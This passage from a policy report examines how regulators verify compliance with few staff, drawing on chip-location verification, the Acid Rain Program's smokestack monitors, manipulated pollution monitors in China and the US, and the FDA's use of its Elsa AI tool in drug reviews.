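| Chip designer | A firmware bug fails honest chips or passes moved ones | It certifies false reports or hides a function in the firmware | A thief with the top keys can create convincing false identities | Nobody can certify new chips or repair flaws | Outside engineers examine the firmware, and inspectors compare reports with real chips |
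| Factory | Some chips get faulty or duplicate keys | It makes unrecorded chips or alters the design | An intruder copies keys during production | Deliveries stop, but existing chips still work | Auditors compare production with sales, and experts take apart a sample |
| Operator of the verifier's servers | A wrong server position or clock gives wrong distances | It records failed checks as passes, or passes as failures | An intruder changes or deletes results | Every chip appears silent | Staff repeat some checks from separate servers and visit some sites |
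| Whoever can push an update | A bad update disables the checks or the chips | It adds a function that owners never agreed to | An attacker installs harmful code on many chips at once | Known flaws stay open | A second team tests each update, and owners try it on a few machines first |

Mistakes and outages are usually easier to notice than lies and thefts. Thousands of owners will complain within hours if the verifier's servers fail, but nobody complains about forged reports for missing chips because they look normal. Staff who investigate only failed checks will miss the most serious cheating, so they also need to visit some sites where every chip has passed.

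Suppose 500 data centres send reports that look normal, but 25 of them are forging theirs. If inspectors choose sites at random, ten visits have about a 40% chance of including at least one of the 25, and 45 visits have about a 90% chance. At BIS's apparent pace, 45 visits would take up most of one overseas officer's year. That is little staff time for a check on the whole system, but a regulator that replaced all its inspectors with pings would lose that check.

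The factory is the hardest of the four for an American regulator to check. About 90% of the most advanced AI chips come from one company, TSMC, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. The board, a group of independent scientists, says states that don't trust each other would need stronger security throughout the supply chain to prevent anyone from smuggling or altering chips before they are installed. A regulator could take apart a few finished chips, but it would need TSMC's production records to find out whether the factory had made extra ones.

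The servers are the easiest to check, because a regulator can run a second set. IAPS's estimate of the set-up cost suggests this would be cheap. The second set should have different operators and administrators, so that a single dishonest employee can't change both sets of results.

Updates pose a different problem because delaying them can improve security or weaken it. If owners test an update for two weeks, they may catch a mistake or a hidden function before it reaches all their chips. But if the update repairs a flaw that attackers already know about, those chips stay exposed for two more weeks. Someone who understands the firmware has to decide which updates are urgent.

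In its brief, the UN board says one advantage of hardware verification is that it doesn't depend on an auditor's capacity to oversee a growing number of AI systems. The board also calls for multilateral audits of the hardware and software to build confidence that they contain no secret backdoors. The total work may well fall, since one audit of a chip design covers every copy of the chip. But these audits require chip and security engineers, while BIS plans to add mainly investigators.

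### Tamper-proof and tamper-evident hardware

A regulator also has to worry about the owner of a data centre. In 2025, researchers found that someone with physical access can forge attestations from widely used processors. Owners always have physical access to their own machines, so an attestation with a valid signature is weak evidence when the owner has a strong reason to cheat.

Nobody can open or alter a tamper-proof device without destroying it. Tamper-evidence is an easier standard to meet, because the hardware only has to retain signs of interference. A numbered seal on a server cabinet doesn't stop a technician with a crowbar, but an inspector can see that the seal is broken or has the wrong number.

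Ansari argues that hardware for AI governance should aim to be tamper-evident, and compares this approach to the verification work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's inspectors return to nuclear sites to examine seals and review camera footage, rather than relying on seals that nobody can break. Ansari also distinguishes between commercial companies, well-resourced groups and states, since hardware that deters a company may not stop an intelligence agency.

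The forgery research supports this approach because the attacks require access to the machine. A forged report may pass a remote server's checks, but opening the machine can leave a broken seal or a gap in the camera footage. If the owner has sold the chips and is forging their reports, an inspector may discover the sale at the next visit just by asking to see the chips, even if the forgery is technically perfect.

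If officials believed a chip was tamper-proof, they would have little reason to inspect it, and the first person to defeat the protection could cheat for years. Officials who expect some attacks to succeed will keep inspectors and have a procedure for replacing compromised keys, so a single failure does less damage.

Seals can't reveal a flaw that someone introduced before the chip was sealed, or the theft of the designer's keys from an office in another country.

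Some equipment could report tampering between visits. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes power meters and network monitors that could be added to existing data centres. They would sign their measurements and a statement that nobody had tampered with the devices. These devices can't observe the calculations inside a chip, so they are less informative but also less threatening to the owner. Their reports have the same weakness as other signed reports, so a regulator would still have to inspect a sample.

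### The case for waiting

Lennart Heim, a researcher who co-wrote *Governing Through the Cloud*, has cautioned against adopting hardware mechanisms prematurely. A flaw in a compulsory mechanism could affect millions of chips, and some hardware flaws can't be fixed with an update. Officials might also relax other controls because they trusted a system that smugglers had already learned to defeat.

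Supporters want officials to relax some of those controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks would let the US sell more chips to trusted countries, because it would no longer have to choose between blocking sales and tolerating smuggling. This would be a benefit if the checks worked, but if they failed, the US would have exported more chips to places where smugglers could divert them.

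The Fund objects to waiting for proof that the technology works worldwide, because nobody can produce that proof without deploying it. This objection is fair for software checks. Nvidia's tool is already in use, so BIS could compare its reports with inspections at a sample of sites and publish the error rate before reducing any other control. If the software performed badly, companies could change or remove it. The objection is much weaker for circuits that can stop a chip, because a mistake could shut down a data centre and might be permanent.

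Waiting is also risky. Hardware controls are feasible partly because so few companies make advanced chips, and Ansari warns that this concentration may be ending while the most useful mechanisms still need years of development. But experts disagree about whether strong hardware verification between rival states is possible at all. The estimates that the UN board collected range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. That uncertainty is a reason to fund prototypes now, but not to plan a regulator's staffing around them.

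### The sovereignty objection

A foreign government may object even if the technology works. The UN board notes that some countries could see verification as intrusive control over their domestic affairs, and that basic facts such as a data centre's location or capacity could reveal strategic information. Tech Policy Press published a warning that tracking could expose sensitive locations. The Fund says that a ping would locate a chip only to within about 50 miles, which would add little to what the public knows about a large commercial data centre but could matter for a secret military one.

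Open designs are one response to concerns about backdoors. Ansari points to OpenTitan and Caliptra, two published designs for the small security circuit that holds a chip's keys and checks its firmware. Chinese or Malaysian engineers could study such a design themselves instead of relying on Nvidia's assurances. They would still need evidence that the factory had built the published circuit and that the rest of the chip contained no way to bypass it.

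Governments could also share the keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring five out of seven parties to approve any change to a chip's rules, so no single government could add a kill switch. A thief would have to steal five keys instead of one. But any three parties could block a change, even an urgent security repair, by refusing to sign or being unavailable. Each party would also need its own engineers to understand what it was signing.

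The third reply is that companies, not governments, would hold the location data. The Fund says officials would get no live feed, and companies would notify them only about credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It adds that chip operators already track each chip's temperature and power use, data that may reveal more about a customer's work than a rough location does.

Keeping the data with companies makes the system more acceptable to foreign customers but less useful as an independent check. The regulator has to rely on the seller to report its own customers, an arrangement Scott questioned at the hearing. BIS could reduce this dependence by auditing the companies' raw records and choosing which sites to inspect itself. It would need staff for both and the host country's permission for the visits.

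Rival states might not accept a company or each other as the verifier. For the most sensitive work, the UN board suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together. The parties would then not have to trust one country's hardware or inspectors, but each would have to supply its own guards and engineers.

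## Automatic monitors at power plants and pollution stations

Since 1995, instruments in the smokestacks of American power plants have measured sulphur dioxide (SO₂) every hour. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses the readings to decide whether each plant's owner has obeyed the law. A small staff runs this system, and nearly every plant complies. Automatic monitoring has worked less well elsewhere, often because people found ways to influence what the monitors recorded or when they recorded it.

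### How the Acid Rain Program works

Sulphur dioxide from burning coal makes rain acidic, which damages lakes and forests. In 1990 Congress created the Acid Rain Program to reduce these emissions. Each year EPA issues a limited number of allowances, each of which permits a plant to emit one ton. The limit was 9.97 million tons in 2000 and fell to 8.95 million by 2010. Owners can trade or save allowances, but at the end of each year they must have enough to cover what their plants emitted.

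Every coal-fired unit (a boiler and the generator it drives) must have a system that continuously measures the concentration of SO₂ in the stack and how fast the gas is flowing. Multiplying the two gives the tons emitted in that hour. Units that burn oil or gas can instead calculate their emissions from the fuel they use. The smallest emitters can use a standard rate that EPA has deliberately set too high.

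The company calibrates its monitors daily and sends EPA a file of hourly figures every quarter. *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program*, by three EPA officials (Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte, 2006), describes how software checks the file's format and repeats the calculations for every hour, and how EPA tells the company whether the data are acceptable. Companies can run the same software themselves, so they fix many mistakes before EPA sees them.

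EPA keeps some other tests to itself. For example, it compares the heat a unit produced with the electricity it generated. If the two don't rise and fall together, EPA may put the plant on a list for a visit.

Monitors sometimes break down, which could help an owner who expects high emissions that week. EPA requires companies to fill each gap in the data with a high estimate. The estimate gets higher as the monitor's past availability falls below thresholds such as 95% and 90%. Suppose a unit that normally emits two tons an hour has to report four for each missing hour. A 50-hour breakdown would cost its owner 100 extra allowances, or $30,000 at a 2004 price of $300 each. This gives the owner a good reason to repair the monitor, and no official has to find out why it failed.

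Accurate monitors save their owners money. Companies normally test a monitor against a separate measurement twice a year, but once a year is enough if the two readings are within 7.5% of each other. If the test shows the monitor reads low, the company has to adjust its reported emissions upwards.

Congress set the penalty by law at $2,000 for each excess ton, adjusted for inflation. The owner also gives up one future allowance per excess ton. In 2004, four of the 3,391 units together emitted 465 tons more than their allowances covered, and their owners had to pay about $1.4 million. Buying enough allowances would have cost them about $140,000. EPA generally doesn't need to go to court to collect these penalties.

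### What fewer than 50 employees did

*The U.S. Acid Rain Program* (2007), by Napolitano, Schreifels and other EPA employees, reports that fewer than 50 people at the agency ran the whole programme. It covered about 3,550 units in 2006, or at least 71 for each employee. EPA (2010) counted 3,572 units at 1,231 sites in 2009, or about 25 sites for each employee. More than 99% of units complied in an average year.

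The programme is now slightly smaller, covering 3,236 units at 1,135 power plants in 2023, according to EPA's *Progress Report* (2024). The previous edition, EPA's *Progress Report* (2023), found that every facility had enough allowances in 2022. The staff figure is nearly 20 years old and may be different today, because EPA has since reorganised its air office, as described in E&E News' *EPA advances restructuring, moves Energy Star program*.

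Most of the employees certified and audited monitors or helped companies comply. Schakenbach and colleagues spent a significant part of each week answering technical questions by phone and email. EPA also decided several petitions a month from plants in unusual situations, and wrote a manual of about 380 pages explaining the monitoring rules. Enforcement took much less time, with nine monitoring cases in ten years, each of which could take about 40 hours of staff time.

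The programme was new and had no inspectors to replace, so none of this shows that monitors replaced staff. The monitors let EPA enforce a rule that it could hardly have enforced by hand. If all 3,550 units ran all year, their owners would report about 31 million hourly records. To check them all, fifty people working 1,600 hours each would have to get through nearly 400 an hour.

Companies also do much of the work. They maintain the monitors and pay the people who test them, which is a conflict of interest. To limit it, EPA requires companies to announce each test so that federal or state officials can watch. A company representative must also certify the data and can go to prison for lying. The figure of 50 leaves out the testers and the state officials.

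The simple rule may have saved as much work as the monitors did. EPA doesn't review plants' plans for reducing emissions, and it doesn't approve trades. Companies enter 98% of trades online, and Napolitano and colleagues say handling them takes less than one full-time employee. By contrast, BIS has to decide tens of thousands of export licence applications a year. A compute cap could work like the Acid Rain Program, but licensing would save much less work because someone has to judge each application.

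More complicated rules made more work for EPA. Until 2000 the programme covered mainly the largest plants, so a company could reduce emissions at a covered plant by shifting generation to a plant outside the programme. EPA had to require proof that companies weren't doing this. A compute rule that applied only to some cloud providers would create the same problem, since customers could move their work to the others.

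The compliance rate also has a weakness, because it compares a plant's allowances with the emissions its owner *reported*, so a plant with false readings would count as compliant. But rain measurements, which don't depend on the monitors in the stacks, are separate evidence that the reductions were real. Reported emissions fell by more than 40% between 1990 and 2006, and the amount of sulphate deposited by rain over most of the Northeast and Midwest fell by 25% to 40% over a similar period. More recently, EPA analysed accuracy tests from 2017 to 2021 and found smaller errors than the rules allow.

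### What happened when China automated its stations

Local officials in China had a motive to report clean air because it could help them win promotion. The central government automated the country's air-quality stations, which made the readings harder for officials to alter.

Cities made the change on different days, which let researchers measure its effect. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) used regression discontinuity to make 654 comparisons of pollution readings from just before and just after automation. Actual pollution should not jump on the day a city changes how it reports pollution, so a sudden jump in the readings suggests that the earlier figures were wrong.

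Reported levels of PM₁₀, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. If the new figures were right, the old ones had left out about a quarter of the pollution. In its summary, the American Economic Association (2022) reports an estimated increase in more than 70% of cities, statistically significant in 33 of those, and concludes that manipulation was widespread.

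Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air. If the increases had occurred only because new equipment gives higher readings than old equipment, rich and poor cities should have seen similar increases. The researchers also found that people searched online more often for face masks and air filters after automation, so the false figures had probably discouraged some people from protecting themselves.

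The study measured honesty, not staffing, but it is relevant to compute reporting because regulators have mostly relied on developers to declare their own totals. If officials in many cities could understate pollution by a quarter, a developer might understate its compute by as much. An automatic count could therefore be worth having even if the regulator still needed just as many staff.

### Missing readings and compromised monitors

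In the "Bridgegate" scandal of September 2013, aides to New Jersey's governor caused huge traffic jams by closing lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge. A pollution monitor in Jersey City wasn't recording at the time, and some people suspected that someone had shut it down deliberately.

Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, found that this monitor took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the US and found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. This pattern can't prove intent, because hot weather, for example, often brings smog and might also make equipment fail. But officials know when they have issued an alert, so they could easily turn a monitor off on those days. To deter this, Mu and colleagues consider estimating the missing readings or using satellites.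 Filling the gaps with pessimistic values, as is done for power plants, would also remove most of the motive.

A monitor can mislead even when it works perfectly. Some American stations sample the air once every six days, on a public schedule. Using satellite data, *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) found that the air was significantly worse on the days in between. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to reduce pollution when it would be measured. Rehman objected to periodic chip audits for the same reason. Random checks would avoid the problem at little extra cost, especially if software carried them out.

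Smokestack readings can be doubtful too. China tightened its SO₂ limits for coal plants in July 2014, and the plants' continuous monitors then reported a 13.9% fall in concentrations. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared this fall with satellite measurements, which on average showed a decline about half as large.

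Some difference is normal because a satellite also detects SO₂ from other sources, such as factories, so the difference does not show that half of the reported improvement was invented. But Karplus and colleagues found less agreement in areas where the limits had tightened most, which is where plants had the strongest reason to underreport their emissions.

Having an outside company run the monitors doesn't necessarily solve the problem. China's central government took control of pollution stations from local governments and gave it to firms it had chosen. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that local governments responded by awarding more contracts to the firms that monitored them. According to the paper's slides, a firm's chance of winning such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After these contracts, reported levels of fine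 particles fell by 6%, but satellite measurements didn't change. A compute regulator would therefore need to know who else was paying its auditors.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has to consider that a government itself may be cheating. At many nuclear sites, its cameras and electronic seals send data directly to its offices, so inspectors no longer have to travel just to collect footage or check that a seal is closed. This has reduced routine visits at some sites, but it is hard to say how many inspection days the equipment saved, because the agency also began to visit less often in countries where it had found no sign of secret nuclear activity. Inspectors still have to measure nuclear material and compare it with the operator's accounts, service the equipment, investigate anything odd and make surprise visits.

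### Which of these conditions hold for compute

The Acid Rain Program succeeded with a small staff because it limited a physical quantity, sensors were cheap relative to a power plant, the EPA could check the readings against other evidence, and the penalty was automatic. Compute regulation meets some of these conditions.

Computing operations can be counted, just as tons of SO₂ can. But SO₂ itself causes the harm, while operations are only a rough guide to what a model can do, because a better training method can produce a more capable model with the same compute. A count of operations also doesn't show who the customer is or what the chips are for.

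Cloud providers' billing records already serve as a cheap sensor. Developers' own data centres still lack a chip meter that can withstand tampering.

EPA's experience suggests that a regulator can start with an imperfect instrument. When the agency wrote its rules in 1993, few plants had used monitors to measure the flow of gas in a stack. Field tests showed that companies could achieve an error of 15% immediately, so EPA made that the first limit and announced a limit of 10% from 2000. Many companies and other commenters thought the stricter limit was impossible, but the average error in 2000 was 3.3%. A compute regulator could likewise accept rough estimates of utilisation now and set a date for better ones.

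Independent evidence is harder to find for compute. A power plant can't move, and regulators can check its readings against its fuel purchases, its electricity output and sometimes satellite data. A data centre's electricity bill could expose an owner who falsely claimed that most of the chips were idle, but it couldn't show whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions. Sales records would show the most computing a company could do with its own chips, unless it also had smuggled ones.

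Neither the EU's compute threshold nor the American export rules set a fixed charge for each excess operation. Legislators could create one, but it would have to be large. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. Assuming a chip rents for $2 an hour, exceeding a limit of that size by 10% would take about $14 million of computing. A penalty of ten times that, similar to the ratio in the Acid Rain Program in 2004, would be $140 million. A company that expected to earn billions from the model might pay the penalty rather than comply.

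The requirement to give up future allowances also makes less sense for AI. If a plant emits an extra ton this year and one ton less next year, the total damage is about the same as if it had stayed within its limit. But a developer that has trained a dangerous model can't make up for it by training a smaller one later. A regulator would have to stop the training run before it passed the limit, or have the power to restrict what the developer did with the model.

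The easiest feature to copy may be the treatment of missing data. A regulator could count every hour without a meter reading as if the chip had run at full speed. A company whose chips ran at 40% of their peak would have about 3% added to its total if its meters missed 2% of hours, and 45% if they missed 30%. Most companies would then repair their meters without being told to, which would spare the regulator much of the work of investigating chips that stop reporting.

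This would work less smoothly for chips than for power plants. A plant that has shut down sends no electricity to the grid, which is good evidence that it isn't burning coal. A switched-off chip, however, looks the same to the regulator as one running with its meter disconnected. To avoid charges for idle chips, owners would need trustworthy power readings or an in-person inspection.

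## The FDA's use of AI to review drug companies' filings

Software can check a power plant's hourly readings because it only has to test whether the numbers add up, but much of what a licensing agency reads is evidence and argument that someone has to interpret. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs, receives applications that often exceed 500,000 pages, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Meet Elsa* (2025).

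In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff a language model called Elsa to help them read and write faster. It is the best-known attempt by a licensing agency to speed up expert review with AI. The government had laid off 3,500 FDA employees two months earlier (Fierce Biotech, *FDA, facing 4% budget cut, launches generative AI tool Elsa*), so it is hard to tell what difference Elsa made.

### What reviewers use Elsa for

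Reviewers can ask Elsa to summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels or write code for a database. When the FDA launched Elsa, it said staff were already using the tool to review plans for clinical trials and choose which sites to inspect first.

The first version of Elsa worked much like an ordinary chatbot. A reviewer had to find a document, upload it and ask questions about it. In *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025), one reviewer described uploading test reports and asking whether they departed from international standards. The reviewer then checked the answers and found two minor mistakes.

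Elsa did worse on general questions because its training data ended in April 2024. Two senior officials said it named a former commissioner when they asked who ran the FDA. It also couldn't access many of the documents reviewers needed, according to NBC Palm Springs' *FDA's AI Tool for Drug Approval Faces Accuracy Concerns* (2025).

The FDA tried to fix the access problem with Elsa 4.0, which it released on 6 May 2026 alongside a data platform called HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data). HALO combines more than 40 systems that held applications and other submissions. Staff can now search these records through Elsa without uploading files to each chat.

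In *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, Athni (2026) gives the example of a reviewer assessing a new surgical implant. The reviewer may need earlier submissions, decisions on similar devices, trial results and injury reports, which used to be in separate systems. With HALO, the reviewer can search them all with one query.

Elsa 4.0 can also draw charts, search the web and turn scanned pages into searchable text, and staff can build agents to carry out a series of steps. But the FDA had only begun to connect Elsa to HALO when it announced them. Officials said that HALO keeps each centre's data separate, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*. This protects companies' secrets but may limit searches across drugs and devices.

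Sometime between the first version of Elsa and Elsa 4.0, the FDA replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini. An accuracy test of the first version would therefore be little evidence of how accurate the current one is. A drug regulator has no obvious conflict of interest in using either company's model, but an agency reviewing Anthropic's or Google's safety filings would.

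### The claims and what supports them

The most famous figure about Elsa comes from an anecdote. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said at the launch that one reviewer had a task that used to take two to three days and "now takes six minutes". He did not say what the task was or whether the six minutes included checking the result.

Even if the figure is right, the task was a tiny part of a review. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 gives an average of 7,849 staff hours per application for a novel drug or biological product. Saving three eight-hour days would reduce that by 0.3%. To save a tenth of the hours, reviewers would have to find about 33 such tasks in every application.

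Other official figures mostly measure how widely staff use AI, not how much time it saves. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told Congress in April 2026 that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools. The number of AI uses that the FDA reported rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025, according to a Bipartisan Policy Center study that Bilodeau (2026) cites in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*.

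Hogan Lovells also reports that Tiffany Branch, a senior FDA manager, said AI let the agency process freedom-of-information requests about 85% more efficiently. This could mean that each request takes 85% less time, or that staff handle 85% more requests per hour, which would cut the time per request by about 46%. Either would be a large saving, but finding and preparing records for release is a different job from deciding whether a drug is safe.

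The best-known evidence against Elsa is anecdotal too. Gizmodo recounts that CNN spoke to six current and former FDA employees in July 2025. Three had found Elsa useful for work such as meeting notes and summaries, but three said it cited studies that didn't exist or misrepresented real ones. The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system* reports that Walsh acknowledged the problem and said Elsa was no different from many other language models.

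These complaints are about a model the FDA no longer uses. Language models have improved a lot since mid-2025, and Elsa can now draw on the FDA's own records, so it probably makes fewer mistakes. But the FDA doesn't seem to have published an error rate for any version. When Elsa came out, experts quoted by PharmaVoice asked how the FDA had tested it, and one pointed out that the agency expects companies to validate their own tools.

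As of December 2026, no auditor or outside researcher appears to have evaluated Elsa, the FDA's AI tool. GAO's *FDA* (2026) found that the agency had trouble recruiting, retaining and training staff even before the 2025 cuts, but the report covers the years up to 2024 and so doesn't evaluate Elsa.

### Staffing and review times before and after

The FDA is a better place than BIS to look for an effect of AI, because FDA reviewers have to record their hours. The table combines figures from the performance report and the FDA's *Net Hiring Data (FY 2023-2027)*. Staff had Elsa for only the last four months of fiscal 2025, which ended on 30 September 2025.

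| Measure | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff at the drug and biologics centres, end of year | 7,417 | 6,100 |
| Staff hours per novel application (three-year average) | 7,718 | 7,849 |
| Median time to approval, priority applications | 8.0 months | 8.0 months |
| Median time to approval, standard applications | 11.9 months | 12.0 months |
| Goals for timely review met | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 (preliminary) |
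| Meetings before key stages of development held on time ("Type B") | 80% | 83% (preliminary) |

The FDA's drug and biologics centres lost 18% of their staff in a year, leaving 6,010 employees at the end of December 2025. Steven Grossman, a consultant who writes about the agency, said in *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount* (Eglovitch, 2025) that the remaining employees would have to become 20% more productive to do the same work. He thought this would take several years, if it was possible at all.

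Hours per review rose by 1.7%, but this is weak evidence that Elsa didn't help, because the average covers 36 months and Elsa was available for only four of them. If Elsa had cut the hours by 10% in those four months, the average would have fallen by only about 1%, and a slight increase in the difficulty of applications could have hidden that drop.

Median approval times are even less informative because they follow the FDA's deadlines. The agency aims to decide 90% of priority applications within six months and 90% of standard ones within ten. For novel drugs, these periods start about 60 days after the application arrives, so the usual deadlines are eight and twelve months after submission. If Elsa saves a reviewer a week, the reviewer may spend it on another application and still decide the first one just before its deadline.

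The two missed goals are weak evidence of a slowdown. In each of those categories, the FDA had completed only six or seven reviews, and one was late. The good results are also preliminary. The FDA had met every deadline so far for standard applications for novel drugs, but it had finished only four of the 30 it received that year.

Outside analysts disagreed about whether FDA reviews slowed in 2025. The investment bank RBC Capital Markets found that the FDA missed 11% of its deadlines in the third quarter, compared with an average of 4%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3*. RBC linked the delays to strain within the agency. But Endpoints News looked at all 53 novel drugs approved that year and found that only two took more than 12 months to approve after the FDA accepted them for review. Both were delayed because the FDA needed time to assess new data, according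 to The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*.

Both findings could be right. A list of approved drugs leaves out late applications that are still pending. RBC found that 78% of approvals in the second half of 2025 were on time, down from the usual 85% to 90%. Its analysis also covered changes to drugs already on sale, which the FDA may have given less priority.

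More recent official figures don't settle the matter. The FDA's *FY 2026 Real Time Report* counts 59 approvals between October 2025 and March 2026, but doesn't give how long each review took. It also stops five weeks before Elsa 4.0 was released.

### Why Elsa deserves neither credit nor blame

Staffing, money and policy all changed as use of Elsa spread through the agency. Fees from drug companies rose 6% in fiscal 2025, to $1.46 billion, while the White House proposed cutting the FDA's overall budget by about 4%. A government-wide hiring pause kept the agency from advertising jobs to outsiders. According to PharmaVoice, the FDA was trying to fill about 2,200 positions by mid-2026. It still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

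Makary also launched a voucher programme that gave selected drugs a much faster review. The FDA has since quietly shelved it, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026). Makary and Walsh have both left. Sara Brenner became acting commissioner at the start of December, according to *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026). At least three people have therefore led the agency since Elsa 4.0 came out.

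If reviews became faster during this period, the cause could be the vouchers, the new fees or Elsa. If they became slower, Elsa could still have saved time, but less than the FDA lost when experienced reviewers left. The FDA missed some deadlines before Elsa existed. Fierce Biotech listed several missed between January and June 2025, including one for a GSK lung drug.

The fall in headcount is also a poor measure of the reviewing capacity the FDA lost. The Office of New Drugs, which leads most drug reviews, devoted the equivalent of 1,334 full-time staff to work under the user-fee programme in fiscal 2024 and 1,313 in 2025, a drop of less than 2%. The cuts seem to have fallen mainly on other offices, so the reviewers may have met their deadlines because their numbers had barely changed.

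The FDA may also have protected its deadlines by neglecting other work. In *FDA staffing exodus degrading oversight* (BioCentury, 2025), eight leaders of companies and institutions developing drugs said that staff departures were slowing their dealings with the agency and making its advice worse. Official figures show that the agency became slightly more punctual with several kinds of meeting, but they don't measure the quality of its advice.

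The FDA offered Elsa to everyone at once, which left no comparison group, whereas China automated its pollution stations city by city. The FDA could still run a fair test of new features by giving them to randomly chosen review teams first and comparing the hours each team records. Without such a test, even the next annual report will be hard to interpret, because its three-year average will include 16 months with Elsa but fewer than five with Elsa 4.0.

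### The arithmetic of checking

The FDA says that its experts verify all of Elsa's inputs, analysis and output. If they do, the time a task takes depends much more on the checking than on how fast Elsa writes:

time with the tool = drafting time + (statements checked × time per check)

Suppose a reviewer needs 16 hours to read a set of side-effect reports and write a summary with 60 factual statements. Suppose also that Elsa drafts the summary in six minutes, and the reviewer then checks statements against the reports. These times are assumptions.

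| What the reviewer checks | Total time | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 6 minutes | 99% |
| 12 of the 60 statements, at 8 minutes each | 1 hour 42 minutes | 89% |
| All 60, at 2 minutes each | 2 hours 6 minutes | 87% |
| All 60, at 8 minutes each | 8 hours 6 minutes | 49% |
| All 60, at 16 minutes each | 16 hours 6 minutes | None |

The two-minute check is realistic if each statement links to the exact page that supports it. Sixteen minutes is more likely if the reviewer has to search several databases for the source or prove that a cited study doesn't exist. Elsa 4.0 may therefore save more time by making sources easier to find than by writing better summaries. Companies can also help by making each conclusion in an application clearly traceable to the table behind it, as Hogan Lovells advises.

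Spot checks save more time but can give false confidence. If three of the 60 statements are wrong, a reviewer who checks 12 at random has about a 51% chance of missing all three. The reviewer could improve the odds by checking the statements that matter most, such as the number of deaths, but has to know the subject well to choose them.

Tracing the summary's statements also can't reveal what it left out. If Elsa omits a rare liver injury, the summary may be dangerous even if all 60 statements are correct. To catch the omission, the reviewer has to read the reports. If reading takes ten of the original 16 hours, Elsa can save at most the other six hours minus the six minutes of drafting, or 37% of the original time.

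The right amount of checking depends on how much harm a mistake could do. An error in a safety summary could harm patients, while an error in a list of background documents wastes a few minutes. A staff shortage makes it tempting to check less in both cases. One employee warned that "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable", according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*.

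Athni adds that a mistake may spread further now that Elsa draws on shared data, because staff can reuse a faulty result at later stages of the review. Correcting these mistakes could lengthen reviews. The same article warns of "deskilling", in which reviewers who mostly read summaries may lose the ability to notice when a summary is wrong.

### Clerical work and expert work

Elsa has probably reduced the time staff spend searching, comparing documents and writing summaries. Reviewers' accounts support this, as does the fact that a person can often check such work much faster than do it. FDA officials have also described using AI to sort public comments on proposed rules and to identify low-risk facilities for shorter inspections.

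How much time Elsa saves on a whole review depends on the share of hours spent on such tasks, but the FDA's performance report gives only the total hours. If these tasks took up 30% of a 7,849-hour review and Elsa halved the time they need, including checking, the review would take 15% less time, a saving of nearly 1,200 hours. To make up for an 18% loss of staff with the same halving, the tasks would have to fill about 36% of the hours. Even a perfect tool that needed no checking could save no more than the time these tasks now take.

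The rest of the review is mostly judgement about whether a drug's benefits justify its risks, whether a weak trial is good enough for a disease with no treatment, and what further studies to demand. The early-retirement programme removed many managers with decades of experience in such decisions. One expert told PharmaVoice that these were the people who could find a way forward for an application that didn't fit an existing pattern. Elsa can find earlier cases for their successors, who still have to decide whether those cases are relevant.

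The FDA scheduled about 2,430 formal meetings with drug developers in fiscal 2025, up from 2,215 the year before. AI can prepare the background papers and draft the minutes, but companies attend them to question the people who will judge their application. Inspectors also have to visit sites in person, and FDA officials said in 2026 that inspectors couldn't yet rely on AI in real time during a visit.

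Elsa and HALO have also created work. The FDA had promised the drug industry an updated technology strategy for fiscal 2025, but didn't produce one because it was merging its systems. The biologics centre stopped its modernisation project for the same reason. In September 2026 the agency appointed a deputy commissioner for technology and AI, according to RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*. The FDA will need engineers and testers for as long as it keeps changing the model.

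Legal responsibility remains with the FDA's staff. Under Elsa's disclaimer, human experts must make every regulatory decision, and officials said in 2026 that AI wasn't making any, though they didn't rule it out for the future. The law firm King & Spalding, quoted by PharmaVoice, expects that companies may raise the use of AI when they appeal a decision. To defend itself, the FDA would need to show which parts of a review Elsa drafted, who checked them and how. Reviewers would have to keep those records for every application, since they can't know which companies will appeal.

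## AI review of AI developers' safety filings

A language model can read an AI developer's safety filing in minutes and point out gaps and contradictions. It usually can't check whether the filing is true, because the filing is mostly summary and the evidence usually stays inside the company. A new drug application, by contrast, includes the trial data, so an FDA reviewer can check the company's summary against it.

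### What developers have to file

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require the largest AI developers to document how they manage severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon.

| Law | Main documents | Incident reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Notice that a model has reached the compute threshold; technical documentation that officials can request; a public summary of the training data | Without undue delay |
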